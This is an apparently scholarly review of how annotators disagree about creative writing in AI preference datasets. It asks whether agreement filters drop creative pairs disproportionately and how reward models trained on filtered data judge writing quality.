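Other studies find a similar pattern with different amounts of noise. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, private taste made up 59–75% of the stable variation, depending on the vocal style. But the correlation between a person's two sets of ratings averaged only 0.49 and ranged from −0.13 to 0.78 across individuals. Some raters were close to random while others had firm tastes, so disagreement can't be attributed entirely to taste or entirely to error.

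The method also gives sensible results where taste should hardly matter. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of the gender of unfamiliar faces had a correlation of 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other people's. For ratings of how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37.

### How far pictures can stand in for stories

Abstract art is probably an extreme case. One common measure of shared taste is the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* lists this correlation as 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks.

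*Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes an experiment by Vessel and Rubin that is closer to preference data, because people chose between pairs of images. Individuals chose consistently but agreed little with each other, though they agreed much more about real-world images than about abstract ones. Vessel and Rubin attribute this difference to people attaching similar meanings to real scenes. Stories have characters, places and events, so readers may agree about them more than viewers agree about abstract paintings. A nonsense poem such as the beans recipe might fall in between.

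Some direct evidence suggests that readers share a taste in poetry. The critic I. A. Richards had about 100 literature students write down their impressions of 13 poems and concluded that he had received a hundred different verdicts. But according to *On Elementary Affective Decisions*, a later reanalysis and two new studies of the same poems found significant agreement on 37 of 40 rating scales and very high agreement on liking. However, the poems differed in quality, which makes agreement easier. Group measures can also make agreement look stronger than it is. In Leder and colleagues' study, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, was 0.92 for the artworks, although the average correlation between two women's ratings was only about 0.2.

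Asking annotators to judge for a general reader may not remove much private taste from their labels. Leder and colleagues gave half their participants a similar instruction, to rate each item as other people would. The beholder index fell from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces, but only from 0.74 to 0.68 for artworks, and noise in the artwork ratings rose from 22.6% to 31.1%. The participants seem to have had little idea which artworks other people would like. If annotators have the same difficulty with poems, such an instruction could make their labels noisier without making them much more representative.

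### Annotators who may have no preference

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that disagreement on subjective tasks is signal that researchers should capture after reducing noise through careful data collection. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always have a preference to capture, and they separate genuine preferences from three other kinds of response. A "non-attitude" comes from someone with no preference, and developers should exclude it or give it less weight. A "constructed preference", which the annotator forms on the spot, still carries some information, but developers should interpret it with caution. A "measurement artefact" comes from a misreading or a confusing task, and developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.

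They examined 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, in which the same person had given an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common genuine preferences are overall. In the larger set of near-identical exchanges that the cases came from, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 comparisons, or about 20%.

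The classification also depends on the content. If one person's ratings of a routine greeting vary widely, Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. They call unstable ratings of a debatable answer a constructed preference. Most unstable ratings of poems would presumably count as constructed too, since a poem gives readers plenty to respond to. Their argument therefore seems to support down-weighting inconsistent votes on creative writing rather than discarding them.

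In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Removing inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts, and the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average. Random error alone shouldn't push ratings in one direction. These results are strong evidence that annotators' reliability can affect which label gets the majority.

It is weaker evidence that the removed votes were mistakes. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. A consistency filter could therefore favour harsh judges over those who make finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model. The 18.6% figure concerns ratings of harm, so we can't use it to estimate how many verdicts on fiction would change.

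One of their tests would be hard to use on creative writing. They compared ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and found gaps of more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Such a gap is a reasonable sign of inconsistency when both prompts request the same dangerous instructions. But rewording a poem changes the poem, so a reader who likes only one version may be showing good taste. For creative pairs, researchers would have to rely more on exact repeats and on swapping the order of the responses.

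### What 317 million votes show about shared taste

The largest study of creative preferences is Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including fiction and humour. They didn't ask annotators to compare responses. They collected decisions that people had already made, such as upvotes, awards and book deals, and built 42 prediction tasks from them. They divide preference into four parts:

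preference = checkable part + describable part + indescribable part + (noise and personal preference).

They measure the first three by comparing how well different models predict people's decisions. One model uses only features that a program can check. Another adds criteria that a language model can judge from a written description, such as whether a story has rhythm and reads aloud without stumbles. The full model also trains on the texts. If it predicts better than the model with written criteria, the improvement measures the indescribable part.

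For upvotes on stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the written criteria reached an AUROC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792, where 0.5 is guessing. The criteria therefore captured 57% of the full model's gain over guessing (0.165 of 0.292). Spangher and colleagues tried to close the gap by increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144. This raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, but they estimate that further searching would raise it only to about 0.668. Removing misleading cues, such as the time of posting, also lowered the full model's score, and they put the indescribable part of this task at 34–43%.

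Written criteria worked better for other creative judgments. They captured about 85% of what the full model could predict about upvotes on jokes, and they predicted best-of lists of fiction as well as the full model did. Across the fields, the gap between the criteria and the full model tended to grow with the number of people judging each text.

This is good evidence against the view that judgments of fiction are mostly noise, since no model could predict random votes better than chance. It also suggests a limit to what clearer annotation guidelines can do, since guidelines cover only what someone can put into words. The limit may be less strict than the figures imply, because all the criteria came from automated methods or existing public guidance, and an expert writing a rubric for the task might have done better.

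But the three parts that Spangher and colleagues can predict are all shared taste. Readers who share a taste tend to vote the same way, so these parts don't explain split votes. Any explanation is in the last part of the equation, which combines noise with personal preference.

Vote totals cannot show whether disagreement is error or taste. Suppose 1,000 people read two stories, and each story gets 600 upvotes. The same 600 people might have liked both, or 400 might have liked only the first, 400 only the second, and 200 both. In the second case, 800 readers would have a clear favourite, but the totals are the same. Even with a record of each person's votes, researchers would need repeat votes to know whether those 800 would choose the same story again. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that they have data on individual raters only for academic peer review.

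### Whether trained judges agree more

If disagreement over stories came mainly from carelessness or inexperience, professional readers should agree with each other more than other people do. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report how often professionals agree in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained a small language model to write better fiction, then had three professionals with creative writing experience compare its stories with the original model's. The annotators judged 500 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story.

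Any two of the three annotators agreed on the better story 76.8–84.8% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters that corrects for chance, was 0.548, which Motwani and colleagues call moderate. Kappa is this low partly because the annotators preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on about 58% of pairs, and three would all agree on about 38%.

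These figures show that professionals can agree fairly well about stories, but they don't show that the professionals' training is the reason, since no untrained readers judged the same pairs. The comparison may also have been easy, because one model had been trained specifically to write better stories than the other. The annotators would probably have disagreed more about two stories of similar quality.

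*Warm, lively, rough?*, a study of visual art, compared art history students with untrained psychology students, who scored about a third as high on a test of art knowledge. The art history students agreed with each other about the aesthetic effects of artworks no more than the psychology students did. The study couldn't test the difference for statistical significance, and students are not professional critics, but the result doesn't support the idea that expertise removes disagreement.

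Even if professionals did agree more, their labels might not be closer to what other readers want, because their agreement could come from shared training as well as from careful reading. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria explained the choices of editors and judges better than they explained popular votes, which would make sense if professionals apply standards they have learned to put into words. A developer who replaces crowdworkers with professionals may therefore get labels that are more consistent but reflect a different taste.

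Motwani and colleagues' three annotators could help settle the question by judging some of their pairs again. They agreed with each other about 80% of the time on average. If each also repeated only about 80% of their own choices, noise could account for all their disagreement, but if they repeated 95%, most of the split votes would reflect differences in taste.

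## Do agreement filters remove more creative pairs than others?

An agreement filter removes pairs that annotators split over, whatever the cause, so it removes a larger share of creative pairs than of other pairs if annotators split over creative pairs more often. The evidence that they do is less clear in the original studies than it seems from agreement figures across fields, which are low for jokes, middling for stories and high for facts.

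### Agreement by type of task

*Art or Artifice?* (2023) tested 48 short stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 that language models wrote from the same plots. Three creative writing experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether the fictional world was believable at the sensory level. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 across the questions and averaged 0.41. They agreed least about coherence and the balance of scene and summary, and most about originality of theme and rhetorical complexity.

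*SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) had 20 people judge each of 10,000 tweets and short jokes. Their agreement on how funny the texts were was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12. *FEVER* (2018) had five annotators check each of 7,506 factual claims against Wikipedia, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68.

These three figures shouldn't be ranked against each other, because they measure different things. The funniness figure comes from ratings on a scale, so when some people score everything high, that also counts as disagreement. The wide range of quality among the stories raises their figures, since experts can easily agree that a *New Yorker* story passes a test that a GPT-3.5 story fails. None of the three studies measured agreement on which of two responses was better.

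Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Meaney and colleagues' annotators also said whether each text was meant to be humorous, with an alpha of 0.74. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) reports the same pattern for tweets, with 0.57 for whether a tweet was humorous and 0.16 for how funny it was. The gap remained even among the eleven most active annotators, whose figures were 0.63 and 0.26.

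In both studies, people agreed much more about what kind of text they were reading than about how good it was. This gap is decent evidence that taste divides people, but it probably exaggerates how much. Meaney and colleagues asked people to rate a text's funniness only if they had recognised it as humour, and jokes differ less from each other than from ordinary tweets. They also replaced 301 of 2,364 annotation sessions because the annotators had recognised too few known jokes, which would mainly raise agreement on whether a text was humorous.

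### A worked example

To see what a difference in agreement does to a dataset, take a filter that keeps a pair only if three annotators all prefer the same response. If each annotator independently picks the more popular response with probability p, the filter keeps a share of

p³ + (1 − p)³.

Now take 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are creative. Let p be 0.9 for the ordinary pairs and 0.65 for the creative ones.

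| | Ordinary pairs | Creative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 | 200 |
| Share kept | 73% | 32% |
| After filtering | 584 | 64 |
| Kept pairs labelled against the majority taste | 0.1% | 13.5% |

The creative share falls from 20% to about 10%. About 9 of the 64 remaining creative pairs (14%) still have labels that go against the majority taste, because a unanimous vote sometimes comes from three annotators who all belong to the minority. With single votes, 35% of the labels would go against the majority taste, so the filter does reduce these labels, but it also removes two thirds of the creative pairs.

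The calculation assumes that annotators vote independently, that nobody declares a tie and that one dissenting vote removes a pair. If annotators all favour longer responses, for example, they will agree more often than the calculation predicts. If the same few people judge every pair, the remaining pairs will reflect the preferences those people share. The HelpSteer rules are sometimes more lenient, since they can keep a pair with a 3–2 vote.

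The least realistic assumption is that every creative pair has the same p. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Annotators often disagreed, but how the votes split varied widely from pair to pair.

Writing the share kept as 1/4 + 3(p − 1/2)² shows why this matters. Because of the square, pairs with a high p add more survivors than pairs with a low p take away. If p has an average of p̄ and a variance of v, the average share kept is

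1/4 + 3(p̄ − 1/2)² + 3v.

Suppose half the creative pairs divide readers evenly and the other half divide them 80–20. The average p is still 0.65, but the filter now keeps 25% of the evenly split pairs and 52% of the others, or 38.5% overall. The creative share after filtering is 11.6% instead of 9.8%, so the variation reduces the loss a little. However, about a third of the surviving creative pairs now come from the evenly split half, where unanimous labels are due to chance, and nothing in the filtered dataset would show this.

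### Are the assumed splits realistic?

The example's p of 0.9 for ordinary pairs is optimistic. It implies that two annotators would agree 82% of the time, and annotators of general preference data rarely agree that often. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports 59% agreement on general preference pairs and compares it with the 63% that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

Developers can use such figures to calculate the share of preference pairs a filter keeps, without knowing p. When three annotators choose between two responses, all three pairs of annotators agree if the vote is unanimous, and one pair agrees if it is 2–1. If A is the average agreement between two annotators, the share of unanimous votes is (3A − 1)/2. At 63% agreement, the filter therefore keeps 44.5% of ordinary preference pairs, not 73%. If it still keeps 32% of creative pairs, the creative share would fall from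 20% to about 15%.

The assumed p for creative pairs may be too low. At 0.65, two annotators would agree only 54.5% of the time. Motwani and colleagues' professional judges were unanimous on 70.8% of story pairs, so a unanimity filter would have kept a larger share of those pairs than of typical preference data. Even if those comparisons were easy, they show that creative pairs don't always produce close votes.

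A fair test needs one group of annotators to follow one procedure across many types of task. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* comes close. Its experts compared research reports on many topics, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.503 for law, 0.476 for science, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement is 50% in every topic, a unanimity filter would keep about 63% of the pairs in law, 61% in science, 53% in daily life and 51% in the arts. The same conversion gives 57% for the whole dataset, close to the 57.8% the paper reports.

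This is probably the best available hint of how a filter treats matters of taste. The effect is in the expected direction but much smaller than in the worked example. After filtering, a dataset that was 20% arts and 80% law would be about 17% arts. But research reports about the arts are not creative writing, and readers may agree less about poems than about essays on poetry.

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes actual creative requests. Four annotators compared two responses on each of 1,752 items across 11 types of task, including a "generation" category illustrated by a request for a poem about tacos. The agreement figure is how often one annotator matches the most common answer of the other three, so it isn't comparable with ordinary agreement between two people. The last column estimates what a filter requiring three unanimous votes would keep, assuming no ties and the same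 p for every pair of a given type.

| Type of task | Agreement with the other three | Estimated share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning over numerical data | 74.3% | 53% |
| Extracting information from a text | 73.8% | 52% |
| Generation | 66.3% | 43% |
| Summarising | 63.4% | 39% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% | 38% |
| Open questions | 59.5% | 35% |
| All tasks | 67.0% | 44% |

On these figures, a filter would remove generation pairs at about the average rate. That rate is higher than for numerical pairs but lower than for open questions, where the example given is whether tomatoes contain MSG. Lyu and colleagues suggest that agreement is lower on open-ended tasks because responses can differ in content, detail and tone, and people weigh these differently. The same is true of many requests that are not creative.

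The result seriously weakens the claim that filters single out creative work, but does not refute it. Each category averages only about 160 items, so differences of a few points mean little. A "generation" category may also include practical writing, such as emails, which readers disagree about less than poetry.

### How many disputes involve taste

Zhang and colleagues' study of disputed pairs can also be used to estimate the share of all pairs with disputes involving aesthetic taste. Annotators disputed 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and taste was involved in 14% and 22% of those disputes. That comes to 5.5% of all pairs in MultiPref (0.39 × 0.14) and 5.3% in HelpSteer2 (0.24 × 0.22). Because Zhang and colleagues took the causes from samples of about 100 disputes, the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 9% in MultiPref and from 4% to 7% in HelpSteer2.

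| Cause | Share of all MultiPref pairs | Share of all HelpSteer2 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 14.8% | 10.6% |
| Format | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| Aesthetic taste | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Errors | 5.5% | 5.8% |

The rows overlap, but a filter that removed every disputed pair would remove far more disagreements about length than about taste. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, it would still remove around 500 in which taste played a part, and those could be a large share of the creative pairs.

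Whether an agreement filter removes creative pairs disproportionately depends on their share of all pairs, which the taxonomy doesn't include. If the coders applied the taste category only to creative pairs, such pairs make up at least 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. They would then be overrepresented among disputes if they made up less than 14% of all pairs in MultiPref, or less than 22% in HelpSteer2. Above those thresholds, the figures can't show whether creative pairs are overrepresented, because those disputed for other reasons, such as length, would add to their share of disputes. The count of creative pairs would also have to include help with writing, as the taste category does.

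Real filters also don't remove every disputed pair. HelpSteer2's final limit removed about 10% of samples, although Zhang and colleagues class 24% of pairs as disputed. If the limit removed taste disputes in proportion to their share of all disputes, the removed taste disputes would make up only about 2% of the data.

### Disputed facts and clear creative winners

People don't reliably agree on factual questions. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), crowdworkers judging whether evidence supported medical claims had a kappa of 0.24, and a group with biomedical expertise had a kappa of 0.22. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who verified claims in AI-written news had an alpha of 0.39 on the test set. Together with *FEVER*, this gives a range of 0.22 to 0.68 for factual judgments, which includes the whole range for the story tests. The warning about comparing coefficients applies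 to this comparison, and also to the claim that people agree more about facts than about stories.

*NewsBench* records the experts' reasoning, which shows that they mostly agreed about the facts but disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim stated that "most states" openly call the structure of the UN Security Council illegitimate, and experts could reasonably differ over how much evidence "most" requires. An agreement filter would remove such differences of judgment from factual data, just as it would remove split votes on poems from creative data.

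Many creative pairs have a clear winner. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* ranked the *New Yorker* story first of four 89% of the time, so on average they preferred it to any given model-written story at least that often. If their choices were independent, three experts would be unanimous on at least 70% of such pairs. The experts' counts of how many of the 14 tests a story passed correlated at 0.69, so they agreed more on overall quality than on most of the individual tests.

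People can agree on qualities of writing that are hard to explain. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one language model could convey a concept to another through labelled examples. The models did poorly on concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as comic voice. Yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that were hard for the models to convey.

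Filters that check human labels against a model may remove more creative pairs than filters that compare people with each other. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had human reviewers and a language model judge the same 30 pairs of creative texts. They agreed on the direction of preference for 63.3% of pairs when judging instruction following, but for only 40.0% when judging writing quality. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.544 for instruction following and 0.078 for writing quality.

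The model seems to have had a fairly stable preference about writing quality that the reviewers didn't share. When the researchers reversed the order of the texts, it gave the same verdict on quality 83.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for following instructions. A filter that kept only the labels this model agreed with would have discarded 18 of the 30 human judgments of writing quality and 11 of the 30 on following instructions. With so few pairs and one reviewer for each, these results justify a larger test but don't support a firm conclusion.

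The next table gives the estimates for filters that compare people's judgments. Each row starts with a dataset that is 20% creative, or 20% arts for the research reports.

| Comparison | Other pairs kept | Creative or arts pairs kept | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 73% | 32% | 10% |
| Worked example with varied creative pairs | 73% | 39% | 12% |
| Ordinary pairs at 63% agreement, creative pairs as in the worked example | 45% | 32% | 15% |
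| Law and arts research reports | 63% | 51% | 17% |
| Average task and generation | 44% | 43% | 20% |
| Open questions and generation | 35% | 43% | 23% |

The rows with the largest losses rely on an assumed split for creative pairs. The rows that use measured agreement for both creative and other pairs show a modest loss, no loss or a gain. A moderate loss of creative pairs is plausible, especially if poetry and fiction are more divisive than generation tasks overall, but this evidence doesn't show that filters typically halve the creative share.

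### Which creative pairs survive

A filter can change the creative data even if it removes creative pairs no more often than others. By the same formula as before, the filter keeps 86% of pairs that divide readers 95–5 but only 28% of those that divide them 60–40. The remaining pairs therefore tend to be ones in which one response is visibly worse. For example, the filter will probably keep a pair in which one sonnet scans and the other loses its metre halfway through, and remove a pair of accomplished sonnets, one plain and one ornate.

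*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) had five expert annotators judge pairs of cartoon captions with known differences in rank. Two experts agreed 77.3% of the time when the captions ranked 10th and 1,000th, and 67.7% of the time when they ranked 30th and 300th. A filter that required three of these experts to be unanimous would keep 66% of the pairs with the wider gap and 52% of those with the narrower one. If the dataset began with equal numbers of each, about 56% of the remaining pairs would have the wider gap.

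That is a modest shift, but both groups contain fairly easy comparisons. A caption ranked 30th is presumably much funnier to most people than one ranked 300th. The effect should be stronger when a dataset also includes pairs of captions with almost the same rank, since agreement on those would be closer to 50% and the filter would keep closer to a quarter of them.

Stricter selection can leave training data made up almost entirely of obvious successes and obvious failures. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a system in which several evaluators score single responses for different qualities, and a response must pass a joint test. The system accepted 1,871 of 54,236 candidates, or 3.45%. The accepted responses used as good examples had an average score of 9.2, and those used as bad examples averaged 2.4. Much of that gap comes from the score thresholds rather than from agreement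 alone.

Some developers deliberately create close comparisons. For the research report dataset, developers generated several reports for each question and kept only the two best, because they thought a pair with an obviously weak report teaches a model less about fine distinctions. A unanimity filter would remove many of these close pairs.

The claim that agreement filters favour creative pairs with a clearly better response is better supported than the claim that they remove more creative pairs than others. The first claim depends only on people agreeing more when one response is clearly better, which the caption experiment supports. Filters favour obvious cases in every other kind of data too, such as arithmetic pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong, though obvious arithmetic pairs may cover more of what a reward model needs to learn than obvious creative pairs do.

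### The missing measurement

No published study appears to report how many creative pairs an agreement filter keeps compared with other pairs. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report kappas for general tasks (0.896), science and technology (0.894), code (0.897) and multilingual tasks (0.857). But they calculated these after filtering, so the figures don't show how much the filter removed from each category. Creative writing also has no separate category. *Less Data, Better Alignment* gives only an overall acceptance rate in its pipeline statistics.

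*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study from another field, shows how simple such a report can be. Two experts labelled who was responsible or to blame in a set of situations, and the researchers removed the 1,161 questions, out of 8,800, on which the experts differed. They then published the dataset's make-up before and after. The broad composition hardly changed, but the share of some judgments did. In one part of the data, one blame label rose from 18.3% to 20.8% of questions. The paper also notes that these checks can't recover the disagreements the filter excluded.

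Researchers could do the same for creative pairs with the individual votes that Zhang and colleagues released, which cover about 10,000 MultiPref pairs and about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. The work would have four steps:

1. Two people sort the prompts into creative and other requests without seeing the votes. They keep fiction, poetry and humour separate from emails and editing, and report how often they agree.
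2. For HelpSteer2, the researchers compare the restored dataset with the public one. The pairs that appear only in the restored version are the ones that the real filter removed, so no simulation is necessary.
3. For MultiPref, they simulate a three-vote filter by taking every possible set of three from the four votes. Leaving ties aside, a 4–0 pair always survives, a 3–1 pair survives a quarter of the time and a 2–2 pair never does.
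4. They report the share kept in each category, and repeat the comparison among pairs with similar differences in length, format and model quality.

The last step matters because creative pairs may differ from others in ways unrelated to taste. For example, if responses to creative prompts vary more in length, a higher removal rate could reflect disputes about verbosity. In MultiPref, researchers could also compare crowdworkers with experts to see whether the gap in removal rates depends on who votes.

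In the worked example, the two survival rates differ by 41 percentage points. The law and arts figures suggest a difference of 12 points, and Lyu and colleagues' figures suggest almost none. The datasets are large enough for one study to tell these apart. If a tenth of MultiPref's pairs are creative, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points, or somewhat more if many pairs share a prompt.

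Finding out which kinds of creative pairs the filter removes would take new annotation. Fresh readers could answer Chua and colleagues' question about acceptability for each response in a sample of kept and removed creative pairs. If the removed pairs more often contain two acceptable responses, the filter is discarding choices between good pieces of writing. Researchers could also repeatedly draw three of the 25 votes per pair in *Artificial Hivemind* at random and see which pairs usually survive the filter.

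The HelpSteer2 comparison could still miss some of the loss, because the restored dataset may not include votes from annotators whose work Scale AI had already removed. A difference between vendors can also look like a difference between tasks. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the multilingual annotators worked for a different company and gave more hedged judgments than the others. Wang and colleagues think this may reflect how each vendor trained its staff. Researchers who compare creative pairs with other pairs would need to check that the same people judged both.

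## What reward models trained on filtered data learn about writing

The pairs that survive an agreement filter tend to have an obvious winner, even if the filter removes creative pairs no more often than others. A reward model trained on them may learn something different about good writing than one trained on all the pairs. The closest thing to a direct test comes from summarisation, where *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) compared reward models trained on pairs with different levels of agreement.

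### Four training sets with different agreement

The researchers used only the pairs of summaries from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that more than one person had judged. Annotators split 11–11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip, but voted 22–0 against a summary that didn't mention that the writer's married boyfriend had separated from his wife.

Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each:

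- The high-agreement set had the pairs with the most agreement and the most votes.
- The low-agreement set had the pairs with the least agreement and the most votes.
- The mixed set covered the range of agreement in the original data.
- The random set was a plain random sample.

They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen pairs. The mixed set produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set produced by far the least accurate. All four sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

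The poor result for the low-agreement set supports part of the case for filtering. An 11–11 vote has no majority, so any hard label on that pair is arbitrary, and a model trained mostly on such labels has little to learn from. But no developer would train on disputed pairs alone, so the practical choice is between agreed pairs and a mixture, and here the mixture did better. The test may have favored the mixture, since a random sample of pairs contains close comparisons as well as easy ones.

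Gooding and Mansoor also checked which qualities each model rewarded. They used SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts rated for factual consistency with the article, coherence (good structure), fluency and relevance. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's scores and the experts' ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training set | Factual consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
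|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Mixed | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Low agreement | 0.41 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The high-agreement model matched the experts much more closely on facts than the mixed model did, at 0.72 against 0.22. The mixed model matched them more closely on coherence, at 0.53 against 0.29. These figures come from early in training, but the pattern was the same when each model was at its most accurate.

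Gooding and Mansoor attribute this to the difference in quality within a pair. People agree when one summary is visibly worse, so a model trained only on agreed pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. This explanation doesn't fit the table perfectly, because they list grammatical mistakes as easy to label and factual correctness as among the hardest to judge without humans, yet the high-agreement model did best on facts.

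Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random and mixed sets had a similar spread of agreement, but the models trained on them differ by 0.35 on factual consistency and 0.15 on coherence. Such large differences suggest that luck, either in the choice of pairs or in training, had a big effect. Agreement may therefore account for only part of the 0.24 gap in coherence between the high-agreement and mixed models.

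The random set is the better comparison for a developer deciding whether to filter, because it resembles unfiltered data. Moving from random to high-agreement pairs raised the correlation with factual consistency from 0.57 to 0.72, but lowered the correlations with coherence (from 0.38 to 0.29), fluency (from 0.73 to 0.67) and relevance (from 0.57 to 0.46). This trade-off is milder than in the comparison with the mixed set, but in the same direction.

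When Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a small summariser, the mixed set gave the highest ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with a reference summary. The high-agreement set did not improve two of the three ROUGE scores.

The mixed set's advantage on summaries might not carry over to fiction. A summary can be checked against its source, and "coherence" in SummEval means orderly structure, not voice or originality. Readers may also disagree about fiction for different reasons. Close votes on summaries seem to come largely from small differences in quality, which a reward model can learn by combining many weak preferences. But if readers of fiction split evenly because they have firm and opposite tastes, a model that gives each response a single score gains nothing from the extra pairs.

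### Later work on the same question

No direct replication seems to have appeared for summaries or stories. *Less Data, Better Alignment* comes fairly close because it compares filtered and unfiltered sets of equal size, but its evaluators are three copies of one language model rather than human voters. It also trains another language model on the responses they select, without using a reward model.

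Models trained on filtered data scored higher on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o scores answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale. A model trained on 1,871 responses that passed the full filter scored 7.50, compared with 7.20 for one trained on the same number chosen without the agreement rule and 7.10 for one trained on the same number chosen at random.

The advantage didn't extend to writing. In the MT-Bench writing category, the filtered model scored 8.15, while a model trained by the same method on 20,000 rows of ordinary preference data scored 8.20. The starting model scored 7.90. MT-Bench has eight categories, each presumably with about ten questions, so these scores are weak evidence.

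It is also unclear whether the agreement rule did what the paper describes. The filter accepts a response as a good example only if all three scores are at least 7, and as a bad example only if all three are at most 4. Scores that pass either test lie within about 3 points of each other, so their variance can't exceed about 2 by the population formula or about 3 by the sample formula. The agreement rule excludes only variances of 2.5 or more, so it would exclude nothing by the first formula and only sets such as 7, 7 and 10 by the second. Yet the paper reports that dropping the rule increased accepted responses from 1,871 to about 4,297.

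### When helpful means correct

A reward model can learn to focus on facts for reasons other than filtering. In HelpSteer2, where the researchers dropped samples whose helpfulness scores differed too much, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943, so either score accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. In the original HelpSteer, the correlation was 0.853, which corresponds to about 73% of the variation.

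Wang and colleagues attribute the change to better responses. The language models that wrote them had improved, and the average coherence score had reached 3.64 out of 4. Because nearly every response was coherent, factual accuracy mattered more in deciding which ones were helpful. The other correlations fit this explanation. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.635 in HelpSteer to 0.498 in HelpSteer2, as one would expect when coherence scores vary less.

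The annotation process may also have contributed. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 combines several scores, which removes some random error. Comparing the correlation before and after the team dropped disputed samples would show whether the filter had a separate effect.

The 0.943 shows that a reward model trained on these scores could predict helpfulness well while learning little besides correctness. Such a model would work well on a history question, but two competent poems may not contain any factual claims to compare. The figure covers all kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show that annotators judged poems by their accuracy.

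### Judging writing without obvious errors

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to test reward models on pairs where neither response would win by being more correct. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and scripts. Twenty language models wrote the responses. The team removed the roughly 15% of responses with serious grammatical mistakes, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality.

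They tested four scalar reward models, which output only a score, and three generative ones, which write out their reasoning before choosing. The table shows how often each model preferred the response that the annotators had scored higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
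| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models average 52.7%. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors, not to recognise creativity or style. This would fit both the HelpSteer2 correlation and the summarisation experiment, but the results need careful interpretation.

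RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% in one language, and the abstract gives that figure as the accuracy of generative reward models. The other two generative models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and the better of them was no more accurate than the scalar RM-Mistral-7B. Reasoning before choosing may help, but most of generative models' apparent advantage comes from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B.

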